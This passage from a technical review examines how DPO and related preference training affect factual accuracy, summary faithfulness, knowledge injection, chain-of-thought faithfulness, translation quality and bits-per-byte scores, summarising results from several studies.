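Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, showed what happens when the chosen answers come from a better-informed source. They gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents, which made its biographies much more accurate. They then trained the model, without the documents, on 500 people and tested it on another 183:

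| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, base model's more accurate biographies preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

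DPO on the more accurate biographies raised the number of false claims by more than half. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on these biographies encouraged the model to write about things it did not know, because they contained facts that were new to it. Facts learned about the people in the training set could not help with the people in the test, but the model could carry over the habit of stating details as if it had the documents at hand.

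The biographies written with documents contained slightly fewer claims than the base model's own (34.5 against 36.4), yet the model wrote 47.6 after DPO, so a simple preference for more claims does not explain the result. SFT on the same biographies did far less damage, so the contrast with the model's own answers seems to have been the larger problem.

Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary alignment training has the same two weaknesses. Human-written examples for SFT can contain facts that are new to the model, and reward models' higher scores for longer, more detailed answers can lead it to make more false claims.

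Lin and colleagues' remedy, FLAME, first has a language model decide whether a prompt needs a factual answer. "Give me a brief history of coffee" does, but a request for a story about a pig on the moon doesn't. For factual prompts, SFT uses answers written by the base model instead of by people, and DPO adds pairs that contrast the model's most and least accurate answers. Lin and colleagues discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction, so that accuracy remained the main difference.

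They tested this on Llama 2 70B. The new model's FActScore on biographies was 5.6 points higher than that of a model trained with standard SFT and DPO. A judge preferred the new model's general answers 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not make it less helpful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also filters its pairs. It samples ten responses per prompt, scores them for factuality, and drops any prompt without a pair that meets its conditions, which leaves 3,700 pairs.

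Even a good preference pair can contain correct sentences in its rejected answer and false ones in its chosen answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect and applies the loss only to correct sentences in the chosen answer and incorrect ones in the rejected answer. If a rejected biography has nine correct sentences and one false one, standard DPO penalises all ten, while Mask-DPO penalises only the false one.

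### Summaries with planted errors

For summaries, a developer can create pairs that differ in faithfulness by adding errors to a reference summary. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this in *TrueBrief*, using the reference summary as the chosen answer and the altered version as the rejected one. A language model replaced names, figures and other entities with false ones, then rewrote one or more sentences to add information that was not in the source. The rest of the summary stayed the same, which kept the style of the rejected version close to the original.

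They trained Qwen2.5 models on these pairs. GPT-4o split each new summary into statements and checked them against the source. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that the source supports:

| Parameters | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

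DPO can make summaries more faithful, but it outperformed SFT only in the two smaller models. The larger models already made few errors, so this test could show little difference.

The results also depended on how Lakara and colleagues planted the errors. For the smallest model, false entities alone gave a score of 0.71, slightly below SFT. Adding a small amount of unsupported information raised the score to 0.77, but rewriting half or more of the summary instead brought it back to 0.71. They attribute this drop to the model learning the chosen summary's style instead of its faithfulness when the two summaries differ too much. The scores fit that explanation, although heavy rewriting may also produce errors so obvious that the model learns little from them. The result for false entities suggests that, besides keeping the style constant, the pairs need to contain the kinds of error that the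 model makes.

Longer summaries tended to be less faithful, since each extra statement is another chance to make an error. A length-regularised version of DPO could therefore raise the faithfulness score just by making the model leave things out. Lakara and colleagues guard against this by averaging faithfulness with a rating for completeness. The smallest model's combined score improved from 0.62 to 0.65.

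### When the rejected answer is correct

Preference pairs can also have the opposite problem, where both answers contain the same facts but differ in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) encountered this in *Style-Debiased DPO* while teaching models new knowledge. They first continued pretraining on synthetic text about a set of documents to store the knowledge in the model, then used DPO to help the model recall it when asked.

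For one experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote 26,291 questions about 265 stories, with a correct answer and a short explanation for each. Yamamoto and Kawahara used every question in two formats, multiple choice and free text, which gave 52,582 pairs. GPT-5 mini's answer was always the chosen one, and the answer from the model being trained was always the rejected one, even though about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. In those pairs, standard DPO lowers the probability of correct answers because of their wording or length.

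Their method, style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO), has a judge model compare the rejected answer with the source story and score its agreement from 0 to 1. The score also falls if the answer uses less of the story's wording than the chosen answer does. If the final score is below 0.5, the method treats the rejected answer as wrong and trains on the pair as usual. Otherwise, it reverses the preference and gives the pair a weight $w$. With $m$ for the margin and $p$ for the share of rejected answers that are wrong, the loss for each pair is

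$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(m) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong} \\ -w \log \sigma(-m) & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that two of five rejected answers are wrong and three are correct, so that $w$ is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If every pair differs in style by the same amount, the two ordinary pairs push the model's style by 2 units, and the three reversed pairs push it back by 3 × 2/3 = 2. The style signals cancel, but the factual signal from the two ordinary pairs remains. Standard DPO would push the style by 5 units.

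Removing the pairs with correct rejected answers would not achieve this, because the remaining pairs would still push the model's style in one direction. However, the cancellation is exact only on average over the dataset and at the start of training. It also assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair and separate from the factual difference.

The version they trained also penalises any fall in the probability of a correct rejected answer below its starting value. It leaves the end-of-text token out of the loss, because in early runs the reversed pairs taught the model not to stop. Half the training data was general preference pairs, to limit forgetting.

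### New knowledge and general benchmarks

Yamamoto and Kawahara tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on QuALITY, a set of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the stories, without showing it the text. Continued pretraining raised accuracy from 41.2% to 56.2%. The table compares what different methods added at the same learning rate:

| Training after continued pretraining | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
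|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| DPO without the pairs whose rejected answer was correct | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| SD-DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

SD-DPO's gain is modest. Over three random seeds, its best checkpoints averaged 58.6%, while its last checkpoints averaged 56.8%, only 0.6 points above the starting model. The best checkpoint is the one that scored highest on the test itself, which inflates the best-checkpoint score of every method in the table.

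Yamamoto and Kawahara also report that removing only the reversal lowered the best score from 59.2% to 55.8%, but the run without reversal used twice the learning rate. At that higher rate, the full method reached 56.6%. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison, and reversing the pairs still scores higher there than dropping them.

A second benchmark, AToKE, asks about facts that change over time. The footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then for Arsenal, so the correct answer depends on the period in the question. The results follow the share of rejected answers that were wrong:

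| Model | Wrong rejected answers | Before DPO | DPO | SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Standard DPO did the most damage where most of the rejected answers were correct, and very little where most were wrong. This is better evidence for the proposed cause than the small gain on QuALITY, although each result comes from a single seed.

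General abilities declined mainly before DPO began, because of the new knowledge introduced in continued pretraining. In the QuALITY experiment, the average over six benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, fell from 65.8% to 59.5% during continued pretraining and to 58.7% after SD-DPO. For Llama in the AToKE experiment, the averages were 68.2%, 61.0% and 59.7%. The GSM8K score fell most there, from 77.3% to 51.8% and then to 47.4%. SD-DPO therefore added knowledge with little further loss of general ability.

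### The side effect on length

Although SD-DPO aims to cancel the influence of style, it changed answer length more than standard DPO did. In the multiple-choice pairs, the chosen answers averaged 61 words and the rejected ones 135. The starting model's answers on the QuALITY test averaged 28 words. Standard DPO shortened them to an average of 15 words, further in the direction of the chosen style, while SD-DPO lengthened them to about 200 words at its best checkpoint and 382 at its last.

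Balancing the style signals at the start of training does not keep them balanced later. Two of the safeguards may also have favoured longer answers. One keeps the long rejected answers from losing probability, and the other removes the training signal for when to stop. At the last checkpoint, 14% of answers ran past 1,000 words. These usually answered the question early and then repeated a sentence until they reached the limit.

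The extra length also complicates the accuracy result. The test prompt includes an instruction to reason before answering, but the starting model usually skipped this step, and standard DPO shortened its answers further. SD-DPO made the model recall the story first. One question was why a character, Baxter, couldn't use his own bathroom. The other two models answered straight away that it was out of order. The SD-DPO model described a locked door and a captain who held the key to stop Baxter from leaving the ship, then correctly chose the answer that Baxter was trying to sneak off.

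Some of the gain may therefore come from writing out the reasoning, which is a change of style. Comparing SD-DPO with the starting model prompted to reason at similar length would help separate the two effects. The recalled details are also not always reliable. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that when the model was wrong, it typically produced a coherent but false version of the story, worded as confidently as its correct answers.

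### Whether stated reasoning reflects the decision

A model may give a correct answer and a convincing explanation even if the explanation didn't produce the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether DPO can tie a model's answers more closely to its explanations. For each multiple-choice question, they sampled 40 pieces of reasoning from a model, scored them on one measure of faithfulness, and paired the highest-scoring piece with the lowest-scoring one.

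Four of their measures change the reasoning and record what happens to the probability of the model's original answer:

- **Early Answering** cuts the reasoning short.
- **Adding Mistake** inserts an error.
- **Filler Token** replaces the reasoning with meaningless dots.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three changes should make the original answer less likely, while rewording should make little difference. A fifth measure instead trains the model to forget the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time and checks whether the answer changes.

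Sun and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two question sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. DPO improved the measure it targeted in 29 of 30 cases, and SFT on the highest-scoring reasoning did so in 26 of 30. Training on one of the four text-based measures improved another less often, in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, where chance would give about 36 of 72. Training on the Adding Mistake measure made the Paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model can apparently become more sensitive to changes in its reasoning without distinguishing errors from harmless rewording.

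Gains on the forgetting measure carried over best, with the text-based measures improving in 47 of 55 cases across both question sets. But most changes were small. DPO's average gain across all measures was 0.020, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

The researchers read the Qwen2.5-7B examples whose scores on the text-based measures rose the most, which came from 27 questions. In 15 of these, the score rose sharply on several measures, often because the reasoning now agreed better with the answer, though the answer could still be wrong. For example, when asked which brake pads would stop a car soonest, the model before DPO gave reasoning that favoured dry pads but chose wet ones. After DPO, it chose wet pads again, but its reasoning now stated that water increases friction "because water acts as a bonding agent". Its Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92, although its answer was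 still wrong and its reasoning now contained a false claim.

The other 12 questions had a large gain on only one measure. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains mostly to a reduction in after-the-fact justification, where a model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. But in their detailed analysis, only two of the 12 questions fit this explanation, and in eight others the model had mainly cut redundant text. One of the two was about how we can see that fur colour is inherited. Before DPO, the model's reasoning began with the statement that parents pass on their colour and then went through the options. After DPO, it went through the options before settling on one, and its Early Answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96.

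Such a gain is weak evidence that the model now reaches its answers differently. Early Answering gives a low score when the start of the text reveals the answer, so moving that information to the end can raise the score without changing how the model reaches its answer. The examples that improved most on the forgetting measure were also largely different from those that improved most on the text-based measures, with at most three of 20 in common with any one of them.

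Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Breaking the Chain*. They chose tasks where the model writes a structured intermediate step, such as a checklist, that fully determines the correct decision. They then edited the checklist and checked whether the decision changed to match. In the preference pairs for DPO, the chosen answer followed the edited checklist and the rejected answer kept the original decision.

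On a fact-checking task, DPO raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92%, and the share of decisions that matched the model's own checklist rose from 72% to 93%. But the share that matched both before and after an edit barely changed (31% to 29%), so the model had improved without relying more on its checklist. It could probably judge many claims from what it already knew, since the tested models averaged 82% on this task without any checklist. On a chemistry-grading task, where the grade has to be added up from a list of criteria, the share that matched both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 73%.

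### Style and accuracy in translation

Translation evaluators can compare style and faithfulness directly because they score them separately. Their measure of faithfulness is "accuracy", the absence of additions, omissions and mistranslations. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) set out to improve a 120-billion-parameter model using corrections that human editors had made to an older system's translations. The new model's translations were already better than the edited ones in most respects, but they followed the style guide less closely.

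Standard DPO on these pairs did almost nothing. The share of translations that passed all seven quality checks fell by 0.4 percentage points for Hindi and 0.2 for Turkish, both within the variation between test runs. The researchers' own method, StalePO, replaces the DPO loss with

$$\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are modified implicit rewards for the corrected and original translations. The first term discourages the model from copying the correction, while the second keeps the correction preferable to the original. StalePO also penalises any fall in the probability of a translation that the model itself wrote before training, and its rewards include a KL term for each token.

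The table shows the change in pass rates, in percentage points:

| | Hindi, AI judge | Hindi, professional translators | Turkish, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | +20.9 | +15.9 | +2.3 |
| Fluency | +16.5 | +37.3 | +1.3 |
| Accuracy | −5.4 | −3.5 | +1.0 |
| Terminology | −2.0 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| All seven checks | +14.9 | +13.8 | +4.6 |

For Turkish, style and fluency improved while the other qualities held steady or improved slightly. For Hindi, style improved much more, but accuracy fell. The Hindi style guide recommends everyday words, often borrowed from English, over formal ones derived from Sanskrit. According to the translators, most of the lost accuracy came from minor passages left untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. The model may have overapplied the preference for English loanwords.

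Dhaipule and colleagues filtered the Hindi pairs to keep corrections of style and punctuation, but left the Turkish pairs unfiltered. The narrower set of pairs may therefore have strengthened the style and reduced accuracy. The languages and the amounts of data also differed, so the comparison cannot establish that the filtering was responsible. A developer who looked only at the share of translations that passed every check would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

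### When style and faithfulness conflict

A style conflicts with accuracy when writing in it requires facts the model doesn't have. Llama 2 could imitate the detail of a biography written with documents, but it had to invent much of the content. Numbered lists and plainer sentences don't require extra facts, but training on them can still reduce accuracy if the rejected answers in the preference pairs are mostly correct and training lowers the probability of their content along with their style. In translation, word choice is part of both style and meaning, so even a style that readers want can reduce faithfulness if the model applies it too widely.

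A developer can find out which of these has happened by training the same model on two sets of pairs for the same prompts. The answers in one set differ only in their facts, and those in the other differ only in style. If accuracy falls after training on the second set, the change in style is responsible. Both runs need the same learning rate, number of updates and rule for choosing a checkpoint. Changing the learning rate alone shifted SD-DPO's best score by more than 2 points, which is most of its advantage over the starting model.

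The test should also account for how much the model writes. If a model goes from ten correct and ten false claims per answer to six correct and two false ones, its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but readers get four fewer correct facts. Reporting both counts shows this trade-off. For questions with a single answer, all the models should have the same opportunity to reason before answering.

The final measure should not depend on the text or the judge that supplied the preferences. In the Hindi experiment, SFT on the editors' corrections raised BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 8.4 points, but the references were also editors' corrections. The share of translations that passed all seven checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points.

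## What bits per byte measures and why DPO can raise it

Bits per byte (BPB) measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. It is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text. A higher figure is worse because it means the model gave the text a lower probability. Unlike tests of faithfulness and accuracy, which evaluate what the model writes, BPB requires neither a judge nor a correct answer.

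A chat assistant rarely has to predict an arbitrary document, but a rise in BPB matters to developers who use a model's probabilities to compress text or detect unusual passages. It can also be a sign of wider damage to the model.

### From log-probability to bits per byte

For a text $y$ of $B$ bytes that follows a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 \pi(y \mid x)}{B} = \frac{-\log \pi(y \mid x)}{B \ln 2}$$

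Dividing by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms to bits. A token with a probability of 50% adds one bit to the total, and one with a probability of 25% adds two. A program could use the model's predictions to compress the text to roughly this total size. A byte holds eight bits, so a BPB of 1 means the text would shrink to an eighth of its original size.

Levine and colleagues used BPB to measure how well the base version of talkie, their model trained on text from before 1931, predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. BPB rose for events after the training data ended, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s.

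Perplexity expresses the same information per token. If the text has $T$ tokens, the two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{T}{B}\,\log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, which takes three bits. At four bytes per token, that is a BPB of 0.75. If perplexity rises to 11, each token takes 3.46 bits and BPB rises to 0.86. The same change is therefore a 38% increase in perplexity but only a 15% increase in BPB.

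Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even when they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one tokeniser cuts a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and another cuts it into 80. A model with a perplexity of 8 on the 100 tokens needs 300 bits. A model with a perplexity of 13.5 on the 80 tokens also needs about 300 bits, so the two predict the passage equally well and both have a BPB of 0.75. Marin, an open project that trains language models, chose the Llama 3 tokeniser for its 8-billion-parameter model after it gave better BPB than two alternatives in an experiment. DPO doesn't change the tokeniser, so perplexity and BPB rise or fall together on any given text.

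### What the ideal DPO policy does to a text

The formula for the best policy shows how many bits DPO would add to a text if training reached its optimum. Taking base-2 logarithms of that formula and subtracting the cost under the reference model gives

$$\text{extra bits} = \log_2 Z(x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta \ln 2}$$

The second term reduces the number of bits needed to encode an answer, and the reduction grows with the answer's reward. DPO therefore makes an answer take more bits to encode if its reward is below $\beta \log Z(x)$, and fewer if its reward is above that level.

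If the reference model uses two styles equally often and labellers prefer one of them 65% of the time, the reward gap between the styles is 0.62. The favoured style can then be assigned a reward of 0.62 and the other a reward of zero. With beta at 0.1, $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 493 for the favoured style and 1 for the other, so $Z(x)$ is their average, 247, and its base-2 logarithm is 7.9. A text in the disfavoured style therefore takes 7.9 more bits to encode than it did under the reference model, which adds 0.02 to the BPB of a 400-byte text. With beta at 0.5, the same text would take only 1.2 more bits.

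A text in the favoured style takes one bit less to encode. It cannot save more, because raising a probability from 50% to certainty saves only one bit, but there is no limit to how many bits a text in the disfavoured style can add. If a test collection is split equally between the two styles, the average passage takes 3.5 more bits to encode. BPB falls only if fewer than about 11% of the passages are in the disfavoured style.

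This average rise follows from the same rule that leads some researchers to call likelihood displacement unavoidable. Any change to the policy increases the average number of bits it needs to encode text sampled from the reference model. Human-written text can need fewer or more bits, depending on whether the policy has moved towards it.

One choice of style therefore raises BPB only slightly. A rise of 0.02 is close to the 0.015 improvement that Marin consistently got on a set of web pages by evaluating an average of its model's recent weights instead of the latest ones. Raising BPB from 0.75 to 0.86 over 400 bytes takes 46 extra bits, or nearly six independent choices that each add 7.9 bits. The same rise would result if each of 100 tokens became 27% less likely. A preference about punctuation, contractions or vocabulary could do this, because it applies many times in a passage. Likelihood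 displacement could too, since it can lower the probability of text in both styles.

The formula covers only answers to prompts for which the rewards are known. A newspaper article with no prompt before it is outside the preference data, so its bits per byte after DPO depends on how the weight changes generalise.

### Measurements on the same text

No published study appears to report BPB on the same text immediately before and after DPO alone. The closest evidence compares base models with models that have been through several stages of post-training.

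Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, scored about 80 million words from Dolma, a collection of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. They calculated perplexity per word, which the table also converts to bits:

| Model | Perplexity per word | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 9.80 | 3.29 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after DPO | 12.76 | 3.67 |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 8.76 | 3.13 |
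| Llama 2 7B, base | 9.86 | 3.30 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13.91 | 3.80 |

Because the text is the same, BPB must have risen by the same proportion as bits per word, which is about 12% for OLMo. If a word and its space take six bytes on average, the rise is about 0.06 bits per byte. That is 25 bits over 400 bytes, or roughly three of the style choices in the example, and more than twice the improvement from scaling OLMo from 7 to 13 billion parameters. The rise was even larger for Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so the problem is not specific to DPO.

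The OLMo gap includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives the training order for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper uses the base version to measure how predictable English is.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same direction of change on a wider range of text. It compared Llama 2 and OLMo with tuned versions of them, including Tülu 2. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text, even on chat and instruction data, which resemble the text used in post-training. Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off between predicting text and writing long answers may be inherent, because a model has to limit its uncertainty about what comes next to write a long,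 coherent answer, but has to preserve that uncertainty to predict other people's text well.

A study of historical language models, *A Language Model from 1913*, comes closest to measuring the effect in BPB. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie and their own TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a training cut-off of 1913. They gave each model a short question about an event and scored only the event's description and year. They also asked the models about events from before their cut-offs, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate detail not in the question.

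| Model and post-training | BPB, events before cut-off | BPB, events after cut-off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, none | 1.138 | 1.605 | 2.9% |
| talkie, SFT, online DPO, then SFT again | 1.320 | 1.870 | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM, none | 1.235 | 1.604 | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, SFT on 287,860 examples, 1 pass | 1.227 | 1.616 | 6.2% |
| TypewriterLM, SFT on 1,030 examples, 15 passes | 1.958 | 2.540 | 3.6% |

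Talkie's BPB on events before its cut-off rose by 16% over the whole of post-training, but we cannot tell how much of this came from DPO. In the TypewriterLM results, one pass of SFT through a large dataset left BPB almost unchanged, while 15 passes through a small one raised it by 59%. SFT could therefore account for all or very little of the rise in talkie or OLMo.

The table also shows why higher BPB is poor evidence of lost knowledge. After post-training, talkie answered nearly 12 times as many questions correctly, although it was worse at predicting descriptions of the same kind of event. The base model probably contained much of this knowledge but seldom produced it when asked. Some facts may also have come from the last round of SFT, which used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

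### Isolating the DPO stage

Ai2 publishes both SFT and DPO checkpoints, so anyone can measure what DPO added. The basic test is to score the same documents under both checkpoints and subtract the SFT checkpoint's BPB from the DPO checkpoint's. The documents should cover several kinds of writing, because a rise on web pages may hide a fall on dialogue. Some should also be recent, to reduce the chance that a model has memorised them. Li and colleagues used BBC stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models were developed.

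If BPB has risen between the two checkpoints, the cause could be a missing chat format, sharper probability distributions, a changed style or lost knowledge. Checking the format first makes sense because a format mismatch can distort the other tests.

### A missing chat format

Post-training teaches a model to write replies inside a conversation, with special markers around each turn. A plain document has no such markers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes a related problem in getting models to continue passages of human writing. Base models continued the passage, but instruction-tuned models tended to treat it as a task, for example by summarising it or answering a question in it, so the prompt had to include an instruction to continue in the same style.

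To test for this, a developer can score each document twice under each checkpoint, once on its own and once as the assistant's reply to a neutral request such as "Continue this article". The score should exclude the request and the markers so that it covers the same bytes both times. If DPO raises BPB on the bare document but not on the reply, the missing format explains the rise.

Even tiny differences in format can raise the loss. During the pretraining of Marin's model, the loss fell on some test sets but rose markedly on others, including posts from Reddit and 4chan. The team found that some of the test texts ended with a space, unlike the training data. As training progressed, the model gave those final spaces a lower probability, which raised the average loss even though the model had not lost any knowledge.

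### Sharper distributions

A model can rank the possible next tokens correctly but give the top one too high a probability. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the top-ranked one is correct 80% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 80% needs 0.72 bits per token on average. A model that gives it 95% needs 0.92 bits, because it uses nearly twice as many bits when the other token appears. At four bytes per token, that adds 0.05 to BPB, although both models would predict the same token every time.

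Adjusting the temperature can correct this kind of error. The temperature is a constant that divides all the token scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Raising it flattens the distribution without changing the order of the tokens. In the example, a temperature of 2.1 brings the 95% back to 80%. A developer can find the best temperature for each checkpoint on half of the documents and compare BPB on the other half. If most of the gap disappears, overconfidence was the main cause.

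The Shannon game gives a second check that uses only a model's ranking of tokens. The score is the number of wrong tokens the model ranks above the right one, so overconfidence has no effect. Li and colleagues ran it with Llama 2 on LAMBADA, a set of stories in which the model has to predict the last word. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 7.6 wrong guesses and its chat version averaged 10.0. At 70 billion parameters, the averages were 6.2 and 8.6. Sharper distributions alone cannot explain the chat models' worse scores, though these models were not trained with DPO.

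The same researchers found that tuned models are much more confident about their own text than about human writing. On their own output, the tuned models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well below 70% for the base models. On human writing, the tuned models spread small probabilities over slightly more tokens than the base models did. A model's confidence on generated answers is therefore a poor predictor of its BPB on a newspaper article.

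### Changed style

The effect of style is easiest to see in pairs of texts that state the same facts in different ways. A developer can take a set of documents, rewrite each one in the style that DPO favours, and score both versions before and after DPO. If the original version takes 20 more bits to encode after DPO and the rewritten version takes slightly fewer, the change in style explains the rise. If both take 20 more bits, something else is responsible. The developer compares each version only with its own score before DPO, so a difference in length between the versions does not matter.

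Luo and colleagues showed with a similar experiment that style alone can change how well a model appears to understand a text. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They selected questions that needed no modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of around 1800. Baking cookies, for example, might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model, and rose from 36% to 40% for TypewriterLM. The rewriting kept the subject and the intended difficulty the same, but some of the change in accuracy may come from unfamiliar objects rather than unfamiliar prose.

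Such pairs need to vary the right features of style, and Milička and colleagues offer a way to find them. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts, then compared each model's continuation with the real one on six dimensions, such as how narrative or conversational it was. They scaled the differences by how much the two halves of a human text normally differ. Most models' prose was more informational and less conversational than the human authors', and depended less on context to make its references clear. Running the same comparison on an SFT and a DPO checkpoint would show which of these shifts DPO causes.

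One could then check whether the extra bits fall on the words that carry those features. Tjuatja and Neubig's method does something close to this by grouping words in similar contexts that one model predicts much better than another. The DPO version of OLMo was better at predicting set phrases, such as those beginning "so much the" or "have a word with", while the base version was better at certain names and specialised words, including "genus" in descriptions of fish. A tuned model can have a worse average and still predict many groups of words better. Llama 2's chat version predicted 17 of the 26 groups better than the base model did, even though its overall perplexity was far higher.

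### Lost knowledge

A model's knowledge of a fact shows up in how many fewer bits it needs to encode a true statement than a false one. Suppose the SFT checkpoint needs three fewer bits to encode "1937", the year the bridge opened, than "1932" in an otherwise identical sentence. If the DPO checkpoint needs more bits for both dates but still needs three fewer for "1937", it has kept the fact and changed in some other way. If the difference has shrunk to zero, DPO has erased the fact or made it harder to retrieve.

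Luo and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this test. Talkie's training data could cover events before 1931 but, apart from some leaks, not later ones. If post-training had erased the model's knowledge of the earlier events, BPB should have risen more for them than for the later ones. Instead, it rose by 16% for earlier events and 17% for later ones, so the model kept its advantage on the earlier events. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as the modern vocabulary of later events, but the pattern fits a general change in prediction better than a loss of facts.

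Li and colleagues trained the base and tuned models further on text like the test documents, and the tuned models still predicted such text less well than the base models. If post-training had only hidden the ability to predict it, a little more training might have restored that ability. The result suggests that post-training causes a change that is hard to reverse, but the tuned models may not have lost facts, because they also had to unlearn a style. Repeating the experiment with an SFT and a DPO checkpoint would show whether DPO adds to the damage.

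### Reports of little damage

Some developers report no serious harm from DPO. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model whose weights can take only three values. The team trained it with DPO for two passes over UltraFeedback and another public dataset, with beta at 0.1 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. They observed that DPO moved the model towards the preferred styles without significantly degrading its core capabilities. This was a qualitative judgement, and the report gives no scores from before and after DPO. The learning rate was also less than half of Zephyr's, which may have limited any damage.

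The observation is compatible with a rise in BPB. A model can score as well as before on multiple-choice questions while assigning lower probabilities to ordinary prose, because the score depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability.

A model can learn from rewards and still predict other text almost exactly as well as before. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) reports perplexity before and after training CodeLlama-7B as an agent with reinforcement learning, though not with DPO. Perplexity went from 5.985 to 5.987 on Wikipedia text and changed just as little on code and scientific papers.

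In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) question whether sharper distributions mean a model has lost anything valuable. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task, they sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and measured the model's uncertainty at every token.

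Uncertainty per token fell in every comparison. When Llama wrote code, the base version's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among five equally likely tokens, and the tuned version's to a choice among 1.3. In base models, longer answers tended to have less uncertainty per token, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as growing redundancy. After tuning, the correlation between length and uncertainty per token rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, including from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen3 on coding. Differences in uncertainty per token also became almost three times as strong a predictor of how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning.

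These results are a reason not to treat low uncertainty as a defect in itself. A model that is less uncertain about wording may still vary its ideas. However, uncertainty is not the same as information, and a long answer full of unpredictable errors would score well on the correlation. The tuned models had also been through complete post-training pipelines, so the study does not isolate the effect of DPO.

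The findings are also consistent with higher BPB, because Cheng and colleagues measured text that each model wrote itself, whereas BPB is measured on text from other sources. Li and colleagues found both effects in the same models, which had lower perplexity than their base versions on their own answers and higher perplexity on text from other sources.
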